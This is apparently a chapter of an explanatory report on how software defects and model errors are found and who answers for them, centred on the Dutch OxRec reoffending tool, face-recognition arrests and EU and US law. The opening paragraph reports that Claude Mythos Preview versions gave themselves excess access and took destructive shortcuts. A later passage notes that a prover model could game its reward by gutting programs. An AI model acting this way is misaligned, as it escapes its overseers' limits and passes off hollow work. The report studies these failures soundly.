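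More complicated behaviour may have several causes. During early use inside Anthropic, versions of Mythos Preview sometimes gave themselves more access than they should have had or took destructive shortcuts to finish a task. Anthropic mainly blames a lack of training situations that would have discouraged this, but thinks errors in building the training environments may have contributed. It added new environments that penalise such behaviour and is correcting the errors separately. If the behaviour becomes rarer after both changes, Anthropic will need to test each change on its own to learn how much the defects contributed.

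## How can defects and errors be found before they do harm?

Checking OxRec's output with a calculator and the published formula would have exposed its software defects before anyone used the tool, but finding that the model ranked Dutch offenders less accurately than Swedish ones required data on Dutch offenders. Software defects and model errors therefore need different checks, and a system can pass one kind and fail the other.

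### Comparing a program with a trusted version

A reference implementation is a trusted version of a program that testers compare with another version. For OxRec, a spreadsheet containing the published formulas would be enough. The table shows four tests of the risk of general reoffending within two years, each with a correct score z of 0.

| Test person | Published formula | Faulty program | Program with only the swap repaired |
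|---|---|---|---|
| Detained over six months, no drug misuse | 55.5% | 43.9% | 55.5% |
| Not detained, no drug misuse | 43.9% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Detained under six months, no drug misuse | 55.5% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Detained over six months, drug misuse | 55.5% | 42.4% | 53.7% |

The faulty program fails three of the tests. It passes the short-detention test because two defects cancel out, and it fails that test only once somebody has repaired the swap. This is why programmers rerun all their tests after every repair, a practice called regression testing. Testers should also compare percentages as well as categories. For the drug user, 53.7% and 55.5% are both "high" after the swap is repaired, so comparing categories alone would not reveal the wrong drug parameter.

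OxRec has so few inputs that a computer can test every combination, about 2.9 million. If the program and the spreadsheet agree on all of them, the program computes the published formula correctly, unless the same person wrote both and misread the article. In practice, the defects came to light only when the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid first investigated algorithms.

Programs that train large neural networks have no published answers, but developers often have a simpler version that runs on a single chip. Jiang and colleagues built their tool, TTrace, to compare the two. It gives both versions the same starting parameters and data, runs one training step on a small model, and records the numbers that enter and leave each module, or building block, of the network. For two grids of numbers A and B, it computes the relative difference

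‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Rounding alone causes some difference. To estimate how much, TTrace runs the single-chip version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of a rounding error. As an invented example, suppose this changes one layer's output by 0.5%. If the many-chip version differs by 0.4% at that layer, rounding can explain it, but a difference of 30% points to a defect.

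An early error affects every later calculation, so most of the network may look wrong. To isolate the defect, TTrace can replace each module's input with the same values in both versions, so that only the defective module gives a different output. In the Megatron-LM example, this method identified the faulty module from a single step, while the loss curves took 4,000 steps to separate by 3%.

Developers need to add fewer than ten lines of code and describe how the program splits its work among chips. The comparison cannot reveal a mistake that both versions share, such as a wrong loss function. It could also miss a defect that appears only late in training or only in a very large model.

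### Testing without a right answer

When testers don't know the right output, they may still know how two outputs should relate to each other. They call such a rule a metamorphic relation. For OxRec, the published parameters imply several:

- Changing only the answer on drug misuse from "no" to "yes" must raise the risk of general reoffending.
- The risk within two years must be at least as high as the risk within one year.
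- At any ordinary score z, the formula for detained people must give a higher risk of general reoffending than the formula for non-detained people.

A tester can check these rules without calculating any correct percentages. The detention rule would have exposed the swapped formulas, but the drug misuse rule would have missed the wrong parameter, because 0.512 still raises the risk, though by less than 0.571. Such rules catch fewer defects than a reference implementation, so they are most useful where no reference exists. In face recognition, for example, swapping the two photographs being compared should leave a cosine score unchanged, whoever is in them.

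Redwood Research proposes a test for reward code that is not supposed to read a model's reasoning. Developers would take random training episodes, change only the reasoning text, and compute the reward again. If the reward changes, the code may have read the reasoning. Rewards from a grading model vary somewhat from run to run, so developers would also have to grade unchanged episodes twice to learn how much variation is normal.

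Language models can help to write such tests. TransFuzz, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, starts from an old bug report and looks for other functions that do a similar job. In one report, a PyTorch function that checks whether a graphics chip supports the bf16 number format stopped with an error on a computer without such a chip, instead of returning "no". TransFuzz identified the corresponding function for another type of chip as a likely place for the same mistake. A language model then writes a test with its own expected result, runs it, and checks whether any discrepancy is really a bug. This check is needed because two similar functions may differ for good reasons, and because the expected result will be wrong if the model misinterprets the function. Besides the 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, the tool found 48 crashes in three libraries.

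### How many samples should an auditor check?

An auditor who cannot inspect everything can check a random sample. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that n independent checks all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the accidental grading of reasoning text, which affected about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and under 0.01% in a separate incident with Claude Opus 4.6.

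| Share of cases affected | Chance that 100 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the 8% fault in a few hours by looking at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. It thinks a process that catches most such faults before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. That seems like little work for the training of a leading model, though the estimate comes from outside the company.

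The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the fault on sight. Redwood Research considers it a real possibility in this case that an auditor who hasn't been told to look for reasoning text would see it and move on. If the auditor overlooks half of the affected examples, the 8% fault is as hard to find as a 4% fault, and the chance of missing it in 100 checks rises from 0.02% to 1.7%.

The sample must also come from the whole of training. The fault at Anthropic affected only certain kinds of task, so an auditor who sampled only programming tasks would have missed it. Before the first training run, there may be no representative sample to draw from. Auditors can then check a few episodes from every environment, since episodes in the same environment usually share their reward code. They can also sample more heavily where a mistake would do the most damage. Redwood Research suggests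 doing this for the end of training, where the rarer fault in Opus 4.6 was concentrated.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. Its failure rate p may still be above zero, because a system that fails rarely will often pass a short test. To find an upper limit, we can ask which failure rate would make a perfect result so unlikely that it happens only 5% of the time:

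(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 300 tests in a row, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1%. A system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of 300 tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in 100,000, we need about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, we need about 474,000 in total.

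Each trial also needs a known right answer. A police force that runs 1,000 face searches a year would take 300 years to collect 300,000 trials, even if it later learned the right answer to every search. It could use a large set of test photographs instead, but the trials must be independent. If 300,000 photographs show only 3,000 people, a network that confuses one person with another may do so in all 100 of that person's photographs. For mistakes that depend on the person, the test is closer to 3,000 trials, and the limit is only one in 1,000.

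Distribution shift can make the limit meaningless. The rule of three describes cases like those in the test, and if a share w of the real cases is of a new kind, the failure rate in use is

(1 − w) × p_old + w × p_new

Failure-free trials limit p_old, the failure rate on inputs like those tested, but no number of them provides information about p_new, the failure rate on other kinds of input. Suppose a face recognition system passes 300,000 trials with good photographs, but 5% of the pictures in real use are blurred stills, on which it fails once in 100 searches. Even if it never fails on good photographs, its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, which is 50 times the limit of one in 100,000 implied by the test.

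### Checking a model on the people it will judge

The usual response to distribution shift is local validation, testing a model on recent cases from the place where people will use it. The researchers validated OxRec locally, but they used people from 2011 and 2012 and did the calculations themselves. The probation services could have repeated the validation from 2020, when they had two years of follow-up on the first people they assessed with the tool. If they had used the percentages their own program produced, they would have tested the code and the model together.

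The results would have needed to be broken down by group. The table uses the typical risks from the Dutch sample and assumes that people with short and long detentions reoffend equally often.

| Group | Share of the sample | Average prediction of the faulty program | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained six months or more | 13% | 35% | 44% |
| Detained under six months | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| Not detained | 41% | 35% | 28% |
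| Everyone | | 39% | 37% |

An analyst who saw only the bottom row would probably approve the tool, even though its predictions were 7 to 9 points off for more than half the people.

Small groups are harder to check. Only 6% of the prisoners in the sample were women, so a sample with 180 women would need about 3,000 prisoners. The rule of three also gives weaker bounds for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of 300,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on that group's failure rate is only about one in 1,000.

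Validation after release is also difficult because the tool may change what it predicts. If people with a high score get more treatment and the treatment works, fewer of them reoffend, and an accurate prediction will look too high. Analysts can reduce this problem by recording who got which treatment, but they can seldom remove it.

Monitoring gives faster but weaker evidence. The number of people a tool rates as high risk can be counted every week, without waiting two years. With about 840 assessments a week, of which perhaps 30% are high, chance alone will usually change the high-risk share by less than about 4.4 percentage points between two weeks. A bigger jump suggests that the people, the questions or the code have changed, and somebody should find out which. Monitoring could not have revealed defects that were in OxRec from its first day, but it could have shown whether the repair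 in autumn 2025 had unexpected effects, such as a sudden drop in the percentages for people with short detentions.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

In formal verification, people specify a property that a program should have and prove mathematically that it holds for every allowed input, instead of testing a sample of inputs. This used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years of expert work.

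Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to find any that crash it. A short piece of code, the harness, passes each input to the library being tested. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 existing harnesses into theorems. A program first combined each harness and its library into one executable file, adding checks that make the file crash if it uses memory invalidly. It then generated a precise statement that this file finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.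 Claude wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long. A separate program, the Rocq proof checker, verified each step, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. It found hundreds, including some that random testing is unlikely to find because only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger them.

The theorems apply to single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, under a mathematical model of Linux. Other groups are extending this range. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more widely used.

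A more basic limit is that each theorem covers only what its harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens a file-like object, reads from it once and closes it, and a proof shows that this never crashes. But the reading function compares the requested length with the total size of the data instead of with what is left. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this ordinary use of the library because the harness reads only once.

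Their remedy is a harness that turns its input into any permitted sequence of library calls, so a proof would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges. These are harder to prove because the prover must handle sequences of any length, and someone still has to decide which sequences the library permits.

A proof about software also relies on a model of the chip, the operating system and the compiler. *Keel* (2026) describes a formally verified proof checker for the Linux kernel. Its developers tested it and an unverified checker on about 64 million altered inputs, a method called fuzzing. Keel never crashed or misused memory, while the tests exposed five bugs in the other checker, two of which no other method had found. Fuzzing tests the assumptions behind the proof, such as whether the compiled code behaves as the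 mathematical model predicts, though it adds nothing to the proof itself.

A formal proof cannot show that a face match is right. We could prove that a program never crashes on any photograph, computes every cosine correctly and returns the face with the highest score, and it could still return Robert Dillon's photograph when the man in the picture is somebody else. To prove that the match is right, we would need a formal definition of when two grids of pixels show the same person, and nobody has one. Similarly, a proof could establish that OxRec follows its published formula, but not whether a particular person will reoffend, because that is not a property of the code.

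Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part of verification has moved from constructing proofs to choosing what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but Lim and colleagues' example supports it.

### Can AI review code, including its own?

Anthropic's account of the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code includes a direct comparison of two AI reviewers. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

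| Change | Released | Withdrawn or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, to make answers faster | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April |

Only the deletion of reasoning, which the program wrongly repeated at every turn, was clearly a software defect. The lower effort setting worked as intended, but users preferred better answers to faster ones. The instruction to write briefly also reached the model as intended, but it unexpectedly made the model worse at programming. Weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only during the investigation, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

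The defect went unnoticed in several human and automated code reviews, in unit and end-to-end tests, and in use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after an hour of inactivity, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took over a week to find the cause.

Anthropic then gave the faulty code changes to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. This is encouraging, but it concerns a single bug that engineers already knew about. The comparison did not measure how many false alarms either model would raise in ordinary use, or how many other bugs Opus 4.7 would miss.

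According to Techzine, Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible security flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6%, which leaves about 165 false alarms. The firms had checked fewer than 8% of the reports, so human experts' time was already the bottleneck. The 90.6% rate may not hold for the remaining reports unless the firms checked a representative sample, and it doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed.

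Many of these flaws cause crashes or memory errors that a tool can confirm. The deletion of Claude's reasoning was a logic bug, in which a program runs without crashing but breaks an unwritten rule about what it should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs and reports that the simplest methods worked best.

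Review matters more as AI writes more code. In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The number of defects in this code depends heavily on how developers check it.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the verification project also generated an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language, along with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. On more than 1.7 million random programs, it agreed with CPython, the standard version, 99.95% of the time. The roughly 850 mismatches were all known special cases. So AI-written code can be very reliable when it has both a precise specification and a reference implementation, which most code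 lacks.

The same project also had to guard against bad patches, because a model rewarded for proving that a program never crashes could rewrite the program to do almost nothing. A patch that satisfies the test is still a software defect if it removes something the library was meant to do. Lim and colleagues describe how the developers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every change.

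Tolmach and Klaus mention a third case. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe the code of a related Anthropic product in formal languages, which led to 16 sets of fixes. The fixes don't show whether people or a model had written the faulty code. None of the three cases gives a general defect rate. For a fair comparison, people and models would need to write code for the same tasks, and the same reviewers would need to check both.

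A model reviewing code written by a similar model may miss defects because it makes the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of defects get past both, but if they always miss the same defects, 20% do. Tests, proofs and reviewers with a different background therefore remain valuable even when the AI reviewer is good.

### Releasing gradually and turning back

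Some defects will survive every check, so developers also try to limit the damage. In a staged release, they give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results with the old version before releasing it more widely. Suppose the old version completes 80% of tasks and the new one 77%. With about 1,400 tasks in each group, the developers have about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They need about 2,900 tasks in each group to raise that chance to 80%.

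A staged release exposes early users to any harm and delays improvements for everyone else. It also has to last long enough, since a trial made up of short sessions would not have exposed a defect that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour. Anthropic has promised that any change that might make Claude less capable will go through broader evaluations, a gradual release and a "soak period", in which it runs for a while before it goes further. But engineers saw the deletion of old reasoning as an efficiency improvement, and a change like that might not seem risky enough to qualify.

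A rollback returns users to the previous version. Anthropic, for example, withdrew the instruction about short answers after four days. Rolling back is quick if the old version still works with the rest of the system, but it does not compensate anyone for earlier failures. The deletion defect probably also used up customers' allowances faster than it should have, and Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits. If the defect was in training code, the developers also need a copy of the model from before the defect or a new training run.

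The Dutch probation services had no correct earlier version to return to, so they could only repair OxRec or suspend it. If they suspended it, staff would lose a score they were used to, and their advice might become less consistent. But each week of delay added about 840 assessments from a tool with known defects. If the services had prepared and practised working without OxRec before introducing it, suspending it in July 2025 would have been much less disruptive. The government's Algorithm Register now lists the tool as "In development". The entry was last changed on 16 February 2026, four days after the suspension.

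## Who is responsible, and what does the law require?

Several parties could have prevented OxRec's failures. Seena Fazel's team at Oxford developed the formula and adjusted it to Dutch reoffending rates. The three probation organisations commissioned that work, put the formula into the software their staff use every day (IRIS), and made the tool compulsory. A state secretary answers to parliament for the probation system, and judges and prosecutors read the tool's results.

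### Developer, agencies and ministry

Fazel argues that the faults lay in the local implementation. He is right about the three coding mistakes, because the published formula was correct and the services' program did not follow it. The Inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, also attributes these mistakes to the services' own software, but gives no opinion on the scientific quality of the algorithm.

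Responsibility for the missing variables is harder to divide. According to the Inspectorate, the services chose to leave out migration background, while the developer supplied the constant that replaced it. Such a constant does little harm when researchers validate a model on a whole population, but the services applied the model to individuals.

The Inspectorate mainly criticises how the services were organised. No single person or committee was responsible for the risk tools. Knowledge about algorithms was scattered across the three organisations, staff gave advice about them case by case, and the three boards made the decisions. The services had too few software tests to find the mistakes and did not validate the tools periodically. Swapping two formulas is a mistake any programmer might make, but it lasted seven years because nobody was responsible for checking the tools.

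In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen says that the Inspectorate informed both the ministry and the services of the problem in mid-2025 and delivered its final report in December. Even if staff needed time to prepare for the suspension, the ministry shares responsibility for the roughly seven months in which it knew of the preliminary findings and courts continued to receive OxRec's results.

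Judges could hardly have noticed the error, since the percentage in the report was believable. A defence lawyer who had the client's 13 answers could have recalculated the risk from the published formula, but would have needed a reason to suspect the program.

### Is a regression formula artificial intelligence?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that help law enforcement assess how likely a person is to offend or reoffend. OxRec's use seems to fit, but the requirements apply only if OxRec is an AI system.

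The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The system must have an explicit or implicit objective and infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

The probation services told the Inspectorate that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning. The Inspectorate replied that under the definition, a system "may" adapt, so adaptation is optional. It found the other elements easy to satisfy. A worker enters all 13 answers, but the computer calculates the percentage without human help, which the Inspectorate counts as autonomy. The result goes into the services' records, which are a virtual environment.

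The dispute is mainly about what "inference" means. It must mean more than turning input into output, since a pocket calculator does that too. The Inspectorate relies on the fact that the researchers built the model by applying Cox regression to the records of prisoners whose reoffending outcomes were already known. It considers this supervised machine learning, and guidelines from the European Commission support that reading.

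Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, find this reasoning convincing at first sight but think a narrower reading is defensible. In classical regression, people decide beforehand which variables count and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can learn by itself that young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group. If inference requires that kind of learning, OxRec may fall outside the Act.

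As Bijlsma and colleagues acknowledge, the problem with this objection is that some methods everyone calls machine learning are just as simple. Naive Bayes, which many spam filters use, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure. Criminologists may call a method "statistics" when computer scientists would call it "machine learning". One way to separate the two is by purpose, with statistics explaining relationships and machine learning predicting new cases. By that test, OxRec counts as machine learning.

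The Commission's guidelines include an exception for simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt that OxRec qualifies, because no such rule of thumb would reproduce its results.

The Inspectorate regards OxRec as AI, but not the three sex-offence tools, because people devised those tools' scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues find this distinction unconvincing, since those tools also rest on statistical research and the exception for rules written by people seems to be meant for things like database filters. But if such tools are AI, many credit scores, medical risk charts and forecasts of which students will drop out may be too, and the AI Act would in effect regulate statistics, though not all of those uses would be high-risk. Under a narrow definition, the Act would not cover a formula that can affect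 someone's freedom, even though lawmakers had such formulas in mind when they wrote it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union will ultimately have to decide.

The broad reading seems better for a tool like OxRec, given the purpose of the high-risk list. But neither reading sorts tools by their risk of software defects. A programmer can mistype a points table that people devised as easily as a parameter that a computer estimated, and the person assessed suffers the same harm.

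### What the AI Act would require of OxRec

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. The probation services were probably both, since they put their own version into service for their own staff. If so, they could not pass the provider's duties on to Oxford.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life, but the Act sets no minimum figure. The instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. For OxRec, the researchers' AUC of 0.68 would not have been enough, because it described their calculations and not the program that staff used. A provider that tested only the AUC within each group could have formally met the duty and still missed the swapped formulas.

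Article 10 requires training and test data that suitably represent the people and setting in which the system will be used. This rule mainly concerns model errors. Under it, Swedish prison records from 2001 to 2009 would be hard to defend as data for a system used on Dutch suspects today.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard its output. OxRec's software did not show workers how much each answer counted, which makes its limits difficult to understand.

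Human judgement also keeps OxRec legal. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Inspectorate writes that OxRec appears at first sight to meet that definition. The ban does not apply because workers make the final estimate and use other information. If they merely copied the score, the ban could apply.

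How much accuracy is "appropriate" remains unclear. A system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially published. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

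### From when the rules apply

The Inspectorate wrote in January 2026 that OxRec would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2030. Six months later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on predicting crime solely from profiling |
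| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as reoffending tools (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the amendment kept the 2030 deadline, so the Inspectorate's date still holds for OxRec in its present form. But an older system must comply at once if its design changes significantly after the high-risk rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027. The services are considering whether to remove variables, which would require retraining. If they put the new version into service before that date, they may have until 2030 to comply.

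This could discourage useful maintenance. The Inspectorate wants the services to retrain OxRec periodically, but they could postpone their legal duties by not updating the Swedish parameters. The risk depends largely on whether new parameters in an otherwise unchanged formula count as a significant change in design.

European data protection law already requires an organisation to assess privacy risks before it profiles people in this way. The services had done this for their advisory work as a whole, but their assessment did not mention the algorithms.

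### When is software a defective product?

The AI Act sets obligations for organisations, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products. Manufacturers are liable even if they were not careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a remote server. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

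The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by the same date, and claimants will sue under those national laws. The rules based on the 1985 directive continue to apply to older products, so the new directive does not cover the 2018 version of OxRec.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable uses, and how any ability to keep learning affects it. A manufacturer that still controls the software can also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

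Someone harmed by a silent defect has serious difficulty proving a claim, because the manufacturer holds the code and test records. The directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

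Someone wrongly jailed or rated high risk would still gain little from these rules. The directive compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of private data. It does not cover lost liberty, discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. The Commission proposed a separate directive on claims for harm caused by careless use of AI but withdrew it in 2025.

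### Is a model error a defect if the product keeps its promises?

Suppose a company sells an automated emergency brake and states that it brakes for no reason at most once in a million kilometres. Cars with the brake drive ten billion kilometres a year, so up to 10,000 needless stops a year would be within the stated limit. One of these stops causes a crash and injures a passenger. An engineer would find no software defect, but the legal question is still open because the directive's test is the safety people may expect, not conformity with a specification.

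The manufacturer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. It announced the error rate, and the brake may prevent far more crashes than it causes. If every wrong output made a product defective, any company that sold a useful model would have to pay for all the model's mistakes.

The passenger can answer that the promise was made to the buyer. A fizzy drink bottle that explodes is defective even if the factory correctly predicted that one in a million would. This comparison is only partly convincing, because the exploding bottle differs from its intended design, whereas every copy of the brake has the same parameters and would make the same mistake in the same scene. So the better question is whether the design as a whole is safe enough.

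In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by Boston Scientific, the European Court of Justice held that a court may treat a device as defective if it belongs to a group with a potential defect, without proof that the particular device was faulty. An abnormal failure rate can therefore count as a defect, which suits trained models well, since their errors show up as rates. The Court of Justice did not hold that a normal failure rate rules out liability.

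An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate for some users. A product with a promised failure rate of one in 100,000 meets that rate overall if it fails once in 2,000 uses for 1% of its users and about once in 200,000 for everyone else. That 1% face fifty times the promised rate. If the manufacturer could have foreseen this, the accurate average is a weak defence.

A published error rate is evidence of what people may expect, but it should not settle the case. A claim is stronger if the rate is unusually high for a foreseeable group, or if a known and affordable measure, such as another sensor, would have prevented the mistake. Similarly, in design defect cases, American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed. It is unknown how European courts will treat model errors under the revised directive.

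### Arrests before American courts

In the United States, people arrested after a false face match have generally sued the police under the Constitution. ID Tech reports that S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled in *Osorio v. Kilmer* on 6 November 2026 that the police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

This was an early ruling on a motion to dismiss, at which a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would justify a claim. Nobody has yet proved that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, relied on the match alone. Meredith also refused him, for now, qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer may be able to raise that defense again once evidence has been gathered. The decision does not bind other courts.

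The ruling may help fewer people than it first appears to. In Robert Dillon's case, the police also had a witness who picked his photograph from a line-up, which would ordinarily count as corroboration. A court would have to decide whether it still counts when the face search has already selected a lookalike. Another part of Meredith's reasoning fits Dillon's case better. The judge saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Dillon likewise accuses the police of withholding facts from a judge.

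Randal Reid's case ended in a settlement, without such a ruling. Police in Georgia arrested him in 2022 on a Louisiana warrant after a false match, and he sued the Louisiana officers. A settlement can compensate the person arrested, but it sets no precedent. Dillon is seeking money and, according to the ACLU of Florida, a court order requiring changes in police policy.

Some governments are trying to set rules in advance. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows police to use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups, but leaves each agency to set the percentage. Even a high percentage would not be a reliable guide to the accuracy of a search with a poor surveillance image, because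 NIST's tests mostly use much better photographs.

### Machine-generated evidence at trial

Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would hold a program's output to the same standard as expert testimony when a party presents it at trial without calling an expert. The output would have to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied, as expert testimony already must. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

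The federal judiciary published the draft evidence rule in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force and could not take effect before December 2027, because it still has to go through further committees, the Supreme Court and review by Congress.

Rule 707 would make it easier to challenge an unvalidated program at trial, and a lawyer could use it to ask about both code and error rates. It would not have protected Dillon or Osorio, because the federal evidence rules do not apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant, and prosecutors dropped both cases before trial. The rules also do not apply at sentencing, where an American court would usually consider a reoffending score.

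### Should the law first ask whether a system works?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, by Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst, argues that people debating AI policy often discuss whether a system is fair, transparent or too powerful while assuming that it does what its seller claims. Many deployed systems do not work. Some are built for an impossible task, such as predicting criminality from a person's face. Others have design or coding faults, fail in conditions their developers did not foresee, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

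The order of the questions matters because a system that does not work has few benefits to weigh against its harms. For example, weighing privacy against public safety makes little sense if the system does not improve public safety. Regulation also looks less novel under this argument, because governments already deal with products that fail. Raji and colleagues point to laws on deceptive advertising, warranties and product liability. They also recommend audits, better documentation, and standards or certification that a product must meet.

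The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use existing consumer law against a harmful AI system, without needing a law specific to AI or having to identify the faulty code. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that falsely flagged customers as shoplifters, without testing its accuracy or taking reasonable care to prevent harm. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years.

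The usual reply is that a system can work well and still be unjust. An accurate camera network could help a government track its critics, and greater accuracy would make that worse. A reoffending score could be well calibrated and still penalise people for the neighbourhood they live in.

Both legal questions can apply to OxRec's neighbourhood score. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the score could stand in for ethnicity, because many people with a migration background live in the same districts. The services answered that OxRec did not include a question about ethnicity. The minister at the time said the score reflected social and economic status. The Inspectorate found that neither had explained why the score could not also stand in for ethnicity.

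The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights allows such a variable only if those who use it show that it makes the predictions substantially better, that there is no reasonable alternative, and that the benefits outweigh the harm to individuals and society. The services had said that the neighbourhood score changes the estimated chance by only 0 to 2% on average, which makes the first condition hard to meet. If a new study found a larger benefit, the services would still have to show that the gain justified treating people differently because of where they live.
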